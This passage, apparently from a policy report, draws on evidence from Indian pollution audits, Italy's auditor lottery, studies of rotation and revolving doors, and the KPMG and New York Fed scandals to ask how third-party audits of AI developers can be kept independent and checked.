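The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. The reform began only in January 2015 because the court that had created the audit system had to approve any changes, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the non-profit that supported the experiment. Software now assigns the auditors, and neither the plant nor the regulator can influence the assignment.

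The back-checks had not started by 2019. Officials were still reading the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. None of them explained why, but 3ie suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports how accurate the audits have been since the reform. The 80% fall in false reports came from the full package, including the accuracy bonus, so the cheaper version may not work as well.

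Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the Gujarat system and changed nothing. Then India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors, although another clause still refers to audits assigned by the company. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Government inspectors keep their existing powers, and their findings override an auditor's, but the rules on assignment, fees and conduct don't require anyone to repeat a random sample of the auditors' work. In *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, the environment minister promotes the new audits as a way to enforce standards strictly. The Gujarat results give some reason to doubt that random assignment alone will be enough.

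### Italy's lottery of auditors

Every Italian town must have its budget certified by outside auditors, who serve for three years. The town council used to choose them, but in practice the mayor decided, because the mayor's supporters held the majority. In 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government decided that a computer would draw the auditors by lot from a list of qualified accountants. Each town switched when its auditors' term ended, between December 2012 and 2015.

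Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, estimated the lottery's effect using the dates when auditors' terms ended, which mayors couldn't change. A town whose auditor's term happened to end in 2012 got a randomly drawn auditor two years before a town whose auditor's term ended in 2014. Using data on 5,603 towns from 2007 to 2015, she compared changes in the finances of towns that had switched with changes over the same period in towns that had not. The two groups had followed similar paths before the switch, which makes the comparison more credible.

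The lottery broke up many local relationships. Before it, 57% of auditors got a second term, nearly a third lived in the town they audited, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, each figure was about 1%. Towns with randomly drawn auditors improved their budget surpluses by about €16 per resident, or 8%, and repaid about 8% more debt. They did not cut spending. Their revenue from property tax on homes other than the owner's main residence rose by more than 20% without higher tax rates, apparently because they started to tax properties that owners had failed to declare. Auditors could influence this because their job included advising on tax collection.

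Unlike the Gujarat experiment, this natural experiment covered most of a country and changed how towns got their auditors without changing auditors' pay or adding back-checks. But the lottery brought in new people, sent them further from home and ended their hopes of reappointment, all at once. Vannutelli found stronger effects in towns where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and could have hoped for a second than in towns where the outgoing auditor had already had two. This suggests that the prospect of renewal had made auditors more lenient, but she describes the evidence as only suggestive.

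She also found a weaker effect before the reform. Mayors served five years and auditors three, so some mayors spent part of their term with an auditor they had not picked. Towns ran larger deficits in years when the sitting mayor had chosen the auditor. This effect on the surplus was about half the size of the improvement from random assignment.

It is less certain whether the reports became more honest, because nobody re-audited a sample of the accounts, and a larger surplus doesn't prove that a report was accurate. *Auditors' Conflict of Interest* (Barone, Conti and colleagues, 2020) studied the same reform but found that reported surpluses fell. The researchers concluded that towns had previously been hiding their problems and that independent auditors made the books more truthful. As a check, they used Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first in naturally occurring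 figures (1 about 30% of the time, 9 less than 5%). After the reform, the accounts of towns in central and southern Italy moved closer to the expected pattern, but the accounts for the country as a whole showed no such change.

The two studies disagree about whether surpluses rose or fell. Barone and colleagues included towns in five self-governing regions that had not adopted the reform, while Vannutelli left those regions out because they set their own budget rules. She reran their analysis and concluded that this was the most likely source of the disagreement. ​​​​​​​​​​​​

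Her comparison seems better, since towns under different budget rules make a poor comparison group, but the result deserves some caution because its sign depends on which group is used.

*The value of information for regulatory enforcement* (Vannutelli, Ash and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by looking at what auditors told the national court that oversees town finances. Randomly assigned auditors reported more irregularities, especially in towns at high risk of default and where auditors had previously had stronger local ties. The judges then took more action, and the increase was largest in the high-risk towns. This measure is closer to that of the Gujarat back-checks, although some of the additional irregularities reported could be false alarms.

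A lottery can also assign auditors who know too little. In a newer version of her paper, Vannutelli finds that the benefits were larger where auditors had more expertise. The reform was politically fragile too. In December 2019, large towns regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### Few auditors and few developers

A lottery among AI auditors would have far fewer candidates. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and Italy had more than 150,000 registered accountants who could apply. OpenAI has four assessors. If one of four qualified auditors owns shares in a developer and another sells it data, only two remain eligible, and the developer can stay on good terms with both.

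Even a lottery between two auditors would stop a developer from rewarding leniency with a renewal, but a small pool would do much less than a large one to break up relationships between auditors and developers. If a regulator draws one of four auditors each year, the same auditor returns the following year 25% of the time, compared with about 1% at the end of an auditor's term in Italy. The developer would also have a strong reason to influence which auditors get onto the list for the draw.

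Auditors need time to learn how a developer works, and drawing new ones by lot every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors must do a lot of initial work to get to know a client. An AI auditor could serve for several years as long as the developer had no say in the assignment, its length or what the auditor did next.

The Gujarat experiment also depended on a regulator that punished the worst offenders. An accurate report about an AI model will change a developer's behaviour only if someone can penalise the developer for a bad finding, for example by delaying a release.

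### What a back-check of an AI audit could consist of

A college in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by putting its own probe in the same chimney. Some claims in an AI audit are almost as easy to check. Suppose an auditor reports that a model refused 96% of 500 dangerous requests. A second team could run the same test on the same version of the model, provided the developer had kept an unaltered copy. Models don't answer identically every time, so a difference of one or two percentage points would mean little, but chance would be very unlikely to explain a second result of 90%.

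A judgement that a model's safeguards are adequate is harder to check, because two honest experts may read the same evidence differently. The second team could receive the same records and reach its own verdict before seeing the first team's. A pattern of disagreements might be revealing, though a single one would prove nothing. Suppose the teams disagree on 20 judgements over several audits, and the first team is more lenient in 16 of them. If each team were equally likely to be the more lenient one, the first would be more lenient in at least 16 cases only about 0.6% of the time. The first team might still just have a higher threshold for concern, so the next step would be to check whether it is equally lenient with developers that can't offer it anything.

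Both methods can miss what the first auditor left out, because a back-checker who works only from the published report won't see a worrying log that the auditor ignored. The sample should therefore come from the developer's index of training runs, incidents and test results, including items the auditor never opened. This would also help catch an auditor who had agreed not to look at certain records.

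Another method is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman in which the principal secretly changes something to test the monitor. For an AI audit, an independent body could train a hidden bad behaviour into a copy of a model or insert a fake incident into the records. The right answer would be known in advance, so nobody would have to argue about the auditor's judgement. But somebody at the developer would probably have to help, and that person could warn the auditor. A missed fault could also mean that the auditor was incompetent rather than captured.

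The 20% back-check rate used in Gujarat would work better here if a second team checked part of every audit rather than one whole audit in five, which would mean only one back-check a year if there were five audits. If a report rests on 60 findings and the second team checks 12 at random, it has a 69% chance of catching an auditor who falsified five of them, but only a 20% chance of catching one who falsified a single finding. One false finding may be enough to clear a dangerous model, so the second team should check every finding that could reverse the verdict and a random sample of the rest.

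The back-checkers in Gujarat came from colleges that did not compete for the audits they checked. A government institute or university group could back-check AI audits, if it had the skills and did not depend on the developer for access or money. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a longer period than their two-year experiment, so the back-checkers would need some oversight too.

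The accuracy bonus transfers least well to AI auditing. An auditor in Gujarat could best match the back-check by measuring the pollution properly. If an AI auditor's pay depended on agreeing with a second team's judgement, the safest approach would be to give the conventional opinion and leave out an unusual concern, even a correct one. A bonus would make more sense for test results that another team can reproduce, or for finding planted faults.

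## Statistical studies of rotation, long relationships and future employers

The reforms in Gujarat and Italy changed several of the auditors' incentives at once, so they provide little evidence about how long an auditor can safely stay with one client, or whether it matters that the auditor may later want a job there. Researchers have studied both questions using records of factory inspectors, accountants, patent examiners and garages. Few of these were assigned clients at random, so the strength of the findings depends largely on how well each study rules out explanations other than familiarity with a client or hope of a job there.

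### Inspectors who go back to the same factory

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends investigators to plants that make medical devices. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, compared seven years of these inspections with later product recalls. A bad result reliably predicted recalls when the investigator was visiting the plant for the first time, but not when the same investigator came back. The risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever result the investigator gave. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* puts the increase at 21% for the second visit and 57% after the third.

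Recalls are a better measure here than the number of violations an investigator records, because that number can fall either when the investigator becomes complacent or when the plant improves. Ball called recalls "hard to manipulate" in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*. His co-author Enno Siemsen suspects that managers relax their standards once they know the investigator.

The main weakness is that the FDA may have had reasons for sending the same investigator back. If it tends to do so when a plant has known problems, those plants would have more recalls anyway, though this would less easily explain why the inspection results stopped predicting recalls. The figure for third visits is also much less certain than the one for second visits, because of the 4,767 inspections that Ball and colleagues analysed, 1,285 were an investigator's second visit to a plant and only 285 were third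 or later visits.

Clothing brands and other large buyers hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, which one large audit company carried out in 66 countries. Teams reported fewer violations if they included someone who had audited the factory before. They also reported fewer if the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit, if the team was all male, or if its members had less experience or training.

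Nobody inspected the same factories independently, so the researchers couldn't tell how many violations each team had missed. A factory may have fixed its problems after the first visit, and then a returning auditor would be right to report fewer. The FDA study makes this explanation less convincing, but it covers a different industry.

Short and colleagues suggest that a returning auditor may miss things even if they aren't friendly with the managers. People tend to look where they found something last time. An AI auditor who spent a year on a developer's defences against hackers might focus on those defences again the next year and pay too little attention to a new problem in training.

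Experience in general seems to help, though. Managers of factory auditors told the researchers that seasoned staff learn to spot child labour even when no children are present on the day of the audit. Moving a skilled auditor to another client and replacing them with a beginner both end the familiarity, but only the move keeps that skill.

### New partners at the same accounting firm

The evidence on rotation is better in accounting, because many countries require the partner who leads a company's audit to hand over the client after a fixed number of years. The date of the handover then depends on the rule rather than on how the audit is going.

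China has required a change of audit partner every five years since 2004. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used records of audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts before publication. They concluded that audits were better in the years just before and after a mandatory rotation. A new partner may question what the old one had come to accept, and the old partner may be more careful towards the end, knowing that a successor will soon read the files. But an adjustment doesn't prove that the auditor was right, and a new partner might simply be more cautious.

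The benefit of rotation varied across China. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, followed 273 listed companies and found that audits were better in the three years after a rotation. The improvement was largest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms, and they found none in provinces with more developed legal institutions. Splitting 273 companies by province leaves fairly small groups, so the pattern is more reliable than any exact figure.

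The largest study in the United States, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), found almost no effect. It used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the regulator that inspects auditors. The data covered 17,903 yearly audits of 3,333 companies between 2008 and 2014 and included 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of them because the partner had reached the five-year limit.

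The researchers compared audits of the same company in different years of a partner's term. They looked at inspectors' findings, later corrections to the accounts, and accruals, the part of reported profit that isn't yet cash and that managers can most easily manipulate. Hardly any of these measures changed as the partner's term went on. The accruals result is fairly strong evidence that any change was small, because the data could have revealed one as small as 0.07% of a company's assets per year. Gipper and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the 2021 journal version.

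Two results suggested an effect. Companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the first two years after a rotation, perhaps because the new partner had found old mistakes. Major faults found in the audit firms' own inspections also became slightly more common as a partner's term went on. This second result is weak evidence, because the researchers tested many measures and a result at least that strong would appear by chance about 9% of the time if tenure made no difference.

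The study can't show what happens when an auditor stays for ten years, because American partners have to leave after five. It may also miss some harm within those five years. Audit firms often moved partners early, and when there was no ordinary reason such as retirement or promotion, the outgoing partner's last audit had more faults than usual. If firms remove partners whose audits are going badly, those still there in year five will tend to be the ones whose audits went well, and their work could look steady even if long relationships do some damage.

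### Why China and the United States differ

An American auditor who becomes too comfortable with a client still faces inspectors, lawsuits, and investors who study the accounts. Gipper and colleagues suggest that this pressure, together with the five-year limit, keeps audit quality from falling much, so a new partner has less to correct. Within China, the same rotation rule helped only where the law was weaker, which supports this explanation.

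The researchers also measured different things. The Chinese data record audit adjustments, which show directly what an auditor changed. Most of the American measures concern the published accounts, which depend on the company's honesty and skill as well as the auditor's. A modest change in the auditor's behaviour would therefore be easier to see in the Chinese data.

AI auditing has no equivalent of the American inspectors yet, so rotation might help more than it does in US accounting. But the Chinese provinces that gained most from rotation also had many competing audit firms, and AI developers have only a few auditors to choose from. Rotation may also improve audits without making them reliable, as happened with the three-year limit in Gujarat.

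### A fresh look and lost knowledge

A new auditor notices different things but also knows less about the client. If these effects cancel out, audit quality stays the same even though both are real.

The American records on hours and fees help to separate them. In the first year after a change of partner, the audit team worked substantially longer and the client paid less. Over the rest of the term, hours fell and fees rose. Audit firms therefore seem to have made up for the lost knowledge with extra work and earned the money back later. At large clients, the next partner often shadowed the old one before taking over. A small non-profit auditing an AI model on a fixed grant, with the release three weeks away, may not be able to add hours or arrange shadowing.

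Companies in the study changed audit firms 431 times. The new firms charged much less and worked much longer in the first year. They were also more likely to report serious weaknesses in the company's internal controls, seemingly because they took a fresh look. However, government inspectors were more likely to fault the new firm's audit for lacking enough evidence, seemingly because the old firm's knowledge of the company had been lost.

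These companies had chosen to change audit firms, some probably because they were in trouble or had quarrelled with the old auditor. The weaknesses in their controls may therefore have helped cause the change, rather than being discovered by the new firm. The faults in the audits are harder to explain that way, although a troubled company is also harder to audit. Replacing the lead partner and the reviewing partner at the same time had similar but much smaller effects.

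On this evidence, changing individuals one at a time within an audit firm is less disruptive than changing the firm. But people who work closely together may protect each other. CUHK Business School raises this concern about China, where close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors may defeat the purpose of rotation. A successor who learned everything from the old auditor might accept the same bad explanation from the developer. Changing individuals also doesn't reduce the audit firm's incentive to keep the client.

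### Patent examiners and credit analysts

Rotation deals with relationships an auditor already has. An auditor may also be lenient because of a job it would like to have later.

Many examiners at the US patent office, who decide whether inventions deserve patents, leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at the law firms that file the applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million applications to their examiners and to the firms that later hired some of them. Examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. That is roughly 8 to 12 percentage points, compared with an average grant rate of 63%.

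The researchers compared how the same examiner treated different firms and how different examiners treated the same firm. The result therefore can't come simply from some examiners being generous to everybody, or from some firms filing better applications. The office also assigns applications within each technical field more or less at random, so examiners could not choose easy ones from firms they liked.

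It is still possible that an examiner joined a firm because its applications were impressive, and that the patents were deserved. Several findings make this unlikely:

- Examiners also granted 6% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postcode as their future employer, even though those firms never hired them.
- The favour to future employers was larger in years when firms were hiring a lot of examiners.
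- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old university, an area where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.
- The patents that examiners gave to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important.

The generosity to neighbouring firms matters for AI auditing because an auditor who hopes to work in the industry might go easy on four developers and then join one of them, or none. Counting how many auditors take jobs at developers would miss most of this leniency.

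Credit analysts, who judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, show a similar but smaller bias. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated, and compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before leaving, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at about 10% of a standard deviation.

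Analysts' ratings of companies they later joined had also become less informative, judged by market measures of the companies' credit quality. The analysts may have rated these companies highly and then joined them because they sincerely admired them, but if so, their admiration was not based on better knowledge.

Elisabeth Kempf studied analysts at the rating agency Moody's. According to ProMarket, she found that those who left were on average no worse at rating their future employers, but that their ratings of those employers became less accurate in their last year at the agency. This timing may be useful for designing safeguards. According to *It's Showtime*, Lourie (2014) found that stock analysts set higher price targets for a company they were about to join and were more pessimistic about its competitors. An AI auditor who works with several developers could similarly favour a future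 employer and be harsher on its rivals.

### Enforcers who were tougher

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, often move to private firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. About 31% of them had left for private law firms.

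The leavers' cases generally did not end more leniently, which suggests that they were not trying to win favour. Lawyers who joined firms that specialised in SEC cases had been tougher than others. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than the middle of the range, was associated with damages that were 28% higher, criminal proceedings that were 6.8% more likely and charges against the chief executive that were 7.4% more likely. The researchers argue that these firms wanted skilled lawyers, and that lawyers showed their skill by winning.

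Perhaps the best lawyers won more and got better jobs without trying harder to impress anyone. The researchers controlled for law school and experience, but those are rough measures of ability. There were also some signs of favouritism, as results on certain measures were weaker for lawyers based in Washington who joined specialist firms and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

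More seriously, the study includes only cases the SEC had already brought to court. A lawyer who wanted to do somebody a favour could have dropped the case before that. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found that current and former SEC staff were in contact long before litigation. An AI auditor chooses which logs to request at a similarly early stage, and outsiders would rarely know about that choice.

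This result and the patent study disagree partly because they measured different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how an examiner treated a future employer relative to other firms, while the main SEC result measures how tough a lawyer was in general. A person can build a reputation by being tough on most firms and still go easy on the one that might offer a job.

The future employers also had different interests. A patent firm gains directly when an examiner grants its application. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC loses little when an SEC lawyer wins a case against somebody else, and it learns that the lawyer is good. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes that the effects vary between agencies. It also cites other research suggesting that moves by the SEC's division heads may expose regulators to cultural bias,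 so the effects may vary by job even within one agency.

An AI developer could want a tough auditor or a lenient one. Its safety team would like to hire somebody who can find a subtle flaw, while its managers may prefer somebody who didn't delay the last release. Auditors have more reason to be tough if other possible employers can see their best work. Heavy redaction weakens that incentive, because those employers can't see a clever finding that the developer has cut from the report.

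### Garages that compete for customers

New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much and fixes the price of the test. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. A loyal customer may then bring years of repair work, much as a developer may buy other services from a friendly auditor.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Each additional competitor, up to about the sixth, increased leniency by less than the one before. New garages were the most lenient, probably because they had few regular customers and a high risk of closing.

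Garages are closer together in cities, and city cars may be cleaner for other reasons, so the researchers compared two kinds of test. Cars built before 1996 had a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can cheat by making a temporary adjustment or testing another car. Newer cars had a computerised check that is harder to cheat. Competition raised pass rates significantly more for the older cars, which is hard to explain by cleaner cars alone.

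Competition may also make credit rating agencies more lenient. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn (2011), who found that bond ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. OpenAI has four assessors, so a fifth and a sixth would still fall within the range where extra competitors made New York's garages more lenient. A new AI auditor looking for its first big client would also be in much the same position as a new garage. Both comparisons assume that the developer chooses its auditor.

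*Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, found that when a state tightened its car emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rule changed. This suggests that inspectors were undermining the stricter limits by adjusting the results. A regulator that lowers the danger score at which an AI model needs extra safeguards could see a similar cluster of scores just below the new threshold.

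### How long to stay and how long to wait

The FDA's investigators seem to become less reliable by their second visit to a plant, while American accountants show little decline over five years with a client. The periods are hard to compare, because an investigator visits a plant occasionally and an audit team spends thousands of hours a year on a large client. Accountants also have their work inspected regularly. Five years is probably a reasonable limit for individual AI auditors if their work is inspected too. Otherwise, it would be safer to have a newcomer review the work after a year or two, or to use shorter terms.

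Shorter terms are more disruptive in a field with few experts. An accounting firm can usually find a replacement who already knows the job. In the study by Gipper and colleagues, the average partner had ten years of experience and led the audits of about seven clients. An AI auditor with 20 employees, by contrast, may have only one person who understands a particular kind of test.

If auditors can go straight from one developer to another, shorter terms mean they spend more time learning how developers work, but no more auditors are needed. Developers may refuse this, because the auditor would arrive knowing a rival's methods. Suppose developers need 40 embedded auditors in total, each auditor must wait two years before auditing a rival, and it takes six months to learn how a developer works.

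| Length of each posting | Auditors needed to fill 40 posts | Share of the posting spent learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 56 | 10% |
| 3 years | 67 | 17% |
| 2 years | 80 | 25% |

Cutting the posting from five years to two would require 24 more qualified people, and everyone would spend more of their time learning. A profession with thousands of members could easily find 24 more people, but in AI auditing they might not exist, or the auditors might have to hire them from the developers.

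A cooling-off period before an auditor can join a developer has a different drawback. It makes auditing a less attractive job, though it doesn't remove anyone from auditing and may even keep people there longer. A patent examiner who couldn't join one law firm could join many others, but the few leading developers probably account for a large share of the best-paid jobs that use an AI auditor's skills. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that a cooling-off rule could discourage talented people from joining the patent office and remove a reason to work hard there. deHaan and colleagues expect that the SEC would have to pay more if its staff couldn't leave for private firms. Both problems would be worse for an AI auditing organization, which already pays less than the companies it audits.

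Other safeguards can't easily replace a waiting period before an auditor joins a developer. De Chiara and Schwarz note that protecting whistleblowers can deter bribery because a bribe requires an agreement that somebody could report. The hope of a job can influence an auditor without any such agreement. Kempf's results suggest that the last year before a move deserves the most attention, so a second team could re-examine an auditor's recent work on a developer as soon as the auditor accepts a job there. That would allow a shorter waiting period, although it would miss favours to companies that never made an offer.

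There is less evidence for requiring a long wait in the other direction, from developer to auditor. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not. But that comparison covered only 195 lawyer-case pairs, and few of those lawyers would have owned shares in the companies they prosecuted. Former AI employees often own shares in the developer they worked for, and would need to sell them before auditing it. If they also had to spend a few years away from the industry, AI auditors would lose many of the recruits who know best where a developer might hide something.

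## Case histories of captured inspectorates

Statistical studies can detect an average bias among inspectors, but investigators who read emails and question people under oath can find out how an inspector came to serve the party being inspected, and who noticed. Investigations of four American inspectorates have produced unusually full records of this.

### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

Every year the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of each large accounting firm's audits for faults, and it keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections it found faults in 23 of 50 audits (46%) by KPMG, one of the four largest firms, up from 34% the year before. KPMG responded partly by hiring people from the PCAOB. The SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2019) sets out what happened next,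 which KPMG later admitted.

Brian Sweet had worked on the team that inspected KPMG. When he left to join the firm in spring 2015, he took the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, the partner who oversaw audit quality, told him on his second day to remember where his paycheck came from. The SEC alleged that Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder, who was still an inspector, sent him more confidential material while seeking a job at KPMG. The firm hired her that summer.

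The 2015 list came too late to change much, because KPMG had already locked nearly all the files. In March 2016 another inspector, Jeffrey Wada, who was angry at missing a promotion, phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 clients. KPMG had issued its reports on these clients, but its staff could still edit the files for up to 45 days. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes. To hide the reason, a partner told colleagues that the review covered all 35 banks in a monitoring programme.

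KPMG's usual weak point was checking how much banks set aside for bad loans. That year the inspectors had no criticism of its work on banks' general allowances for such losses, and they cited two of the doctored audits as examples of good quality. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB instead inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks and found faults in this area in six. If each of the seven doctored audits had also had a 60% chance of a fault, the chance of all seven being clean would have been about 0.2%. Ten audits is a small sample, and inspectors who knew about the cheating may have looked harder, but the list clearly helped KPMG a lot.

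In February 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 audits. Sweet warned a partner whose audit was on it, and she began to suspect that KPMG had inside information. The firm's management learned of her suspicions and told the PCAOB.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for illicitly using PCAOB data and for cheating on training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). PCAOB (2022) fined the firm's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise his staff. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in 2019. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both stayed free while they appealed.

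None of the criminal convictions still stands. The wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain property, and in 2022 an appeals court ruled in another case that a government agency's confidential plans for new regulations were not property. Prosecutors then conceded, in their *Motion Information Statement* to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, that the inspection lists weren't property either, because they had value only for regulating. The government dropped the charges against Middendorf and Wada. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that by March 2024 the trial judge had also thrown out the convictions of the four people who had pleaded guilty. Holder had already served eight months. Compliance Week reported that the SEC had separately barred Middendorf's colleagues David Britt and Thomas Whittle from practising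 before it. Those orders did not depend on the wire fraud law.

This ruling could leave the secrets of those who back-check AI auditors less protected than the secrets of developers. An auditor who steals a developer's training method can face charges for theft of trade secrets because the method has commercial value. A list of the records that a back-checker plans to examine may have no commercial value, so the body that runs the back-checks would need a contract or a specific law to protect its secrets from the developer and the auditor.

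KPMG now locks its files within two business days. The PCAOB banned senior staff for one year from seeking jobs at firms they inspect, but a new chairman was already reviewing the ban by January 2018, according to *PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak* (Haggerty, 2018). The new board also dismissed seven senior officials without telling staff why. The *PCAOB governance report* found that this worsened an existing climate of fear and distrust.

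It is hard to tell whether inspections have become more reliable since then, because better audits and a more lenient regulator would both lower the published rate of serious faults. Inspectors found such faults in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer puts the odds of so large a one-year fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. He calls this speculative, because the law keeps draft reports secret.

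### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest US banks and assigns a team of examiners to each. After the 2008 crash, its president, William Dudley, commissioned a review from David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School. Staff told Beim that supervisors deferred too much to banks, which made them slower to look for problems and press for solutions. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) recounts that senior officials asked Beim to take the remark out of his report. He refused, and later said they had given no argument and were simply embarrassed.

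Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs in 2011, two years after Beim's report, and secretly recorded some of her meetings. Journalists published excerpts in September 2014. One conversation was about a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman to hold some shares for it, which made Santander's finances look stronger. Her superior, Michael Silva, called the deal "legal but shady", and the Fed let it go ahead.

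Segarra also claimed that the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to change her findings about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. A judge dismissed her lawsuit because the facts she alleged did not meet the terms of a whistleblower law, according to American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case*. The dismissal did not settle whether her colleagues had been too lenient with Goldman.

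Dudley defended the New York Fed at a Senate Banking Committee hearing in November 2014 (*Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, 2015). He pointed out that its lawyers had found the Santander deal legal, that Spain's central bank had not objected, and that his staff had made Goldman correct any impression that the Fed had approved it. Examiners who lack the power to stop a deal can easily sound deferential on tape. But the Fed had told Congress in 2002 that banks should avoid even borderline deals that could harm their reputations, so its examiners had some grounds to object.

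Dudley said that many of his reforms followed Beim's advice. Examiners' annual reviews now took account of whether they spoke up, and examination teams had to spend more time at the New York Fed's own headquarters. Important decisions had moved to a national committee on which the New York Fed held only 3 of 16 seats. Examiners also had to change banks every three to five years, but Dudley described this as a continuing rule. If a newcomer could see capture within three weeks, that rule can't have been enough to prevent it.

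Dudley cited as evidence of better supervision that the largest banks had more than doubled their core capital since 2009. The added capital made the banks safer, but stricter capital rules could explain the increase even if examiners were as deferential as before. The Fed's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had spotted serious weaknesses but were slow to make the bank fix them. The San Francisco Fed supervised that bank, so its failure doesn't test Dudley's reforms, but the pattern resembles the one Beim described.

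### A former examiner's leaks to Goldman

The day before the hearing, news broke of a leak of confidential documents from the New York Fed to Goldman. Rohit Bansal, a former New York Fed examiner, had joined Goldman in July 2014 to help advise banks, including one he used to examine. He brought confidential documents with him, and Jason Gross, a friend who still worked at the New York Fed, sent him more. New York State's financial regulator counted about 35 documents from Gross, sent on some 20 occasions.

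The Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), a ruling by an administrative judge, describes how Goldman used some of this material. In August Bansal emailed his boss, Joseph Jiampietro, an unpublished framework for examining banks and asked him not to distribute it. Passages from it appeared in a presentation to a client. In September, after dinner with former colleagues, Bansal told Jiampietro by phone that regulators would not raise their confidential rating of his old bank's management. Within a minute of hanging up, Jiampietro called that bank's finance chief and talked for an hour. He denied passing on the rating, but the judge did not find his account credible.

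The New York Fed had tried to keep Bansal away from the bank by barring him for a year from accepting pay as the bank's employee, officer, director or consultant. Goldman's outside lawyers decided that this ruled out only direct work with the bank, so on his first day he joined an internal call about the bank. A cooling-off rule for AI auditors could fail in the same way if it restricts who pays former auditors but not which projects they work on.

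The leak ended after about two months, when Bansal circulated a confidential analysis during a conference call at Goldman and the firm's compliance staff investigated. Goldman fired Bansal and Jiampietro. It paid $50 million to New York State and accepted a three-year limit on some advisory work there, and the Fed fined it another $36.3 million (Federal Reserve Board, 2016). Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. The Fed banned Bansal from banking, and in 2022 Jiampietro accepted a permanent ban without admitting or denying the allegations, as American Banker's *Ex-Goldman banker Jiampietro banned for life by the Fed* reports.

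The Fed also ordered Goldman to improve its controls over confidential information. It lifted that order in November 2021, which suggests that it was satisfied with the new controls. Those controls apply only to Goldman, though, and the next leak could go through any bank that hires examiners.

### Bribes for generic-drug approvals

In 1984 Congress made it much easier to sell generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of brand-name medicines. Instead of repeating the original clinical trials, a manufacturer now only had to show that its copy delivered the same drug to the body in the same way. Applications poured into a small division of the FDA. The first company to win approval for a copy could often take a large share of the market, so a place near the front of the queue was worth millions of dollars.

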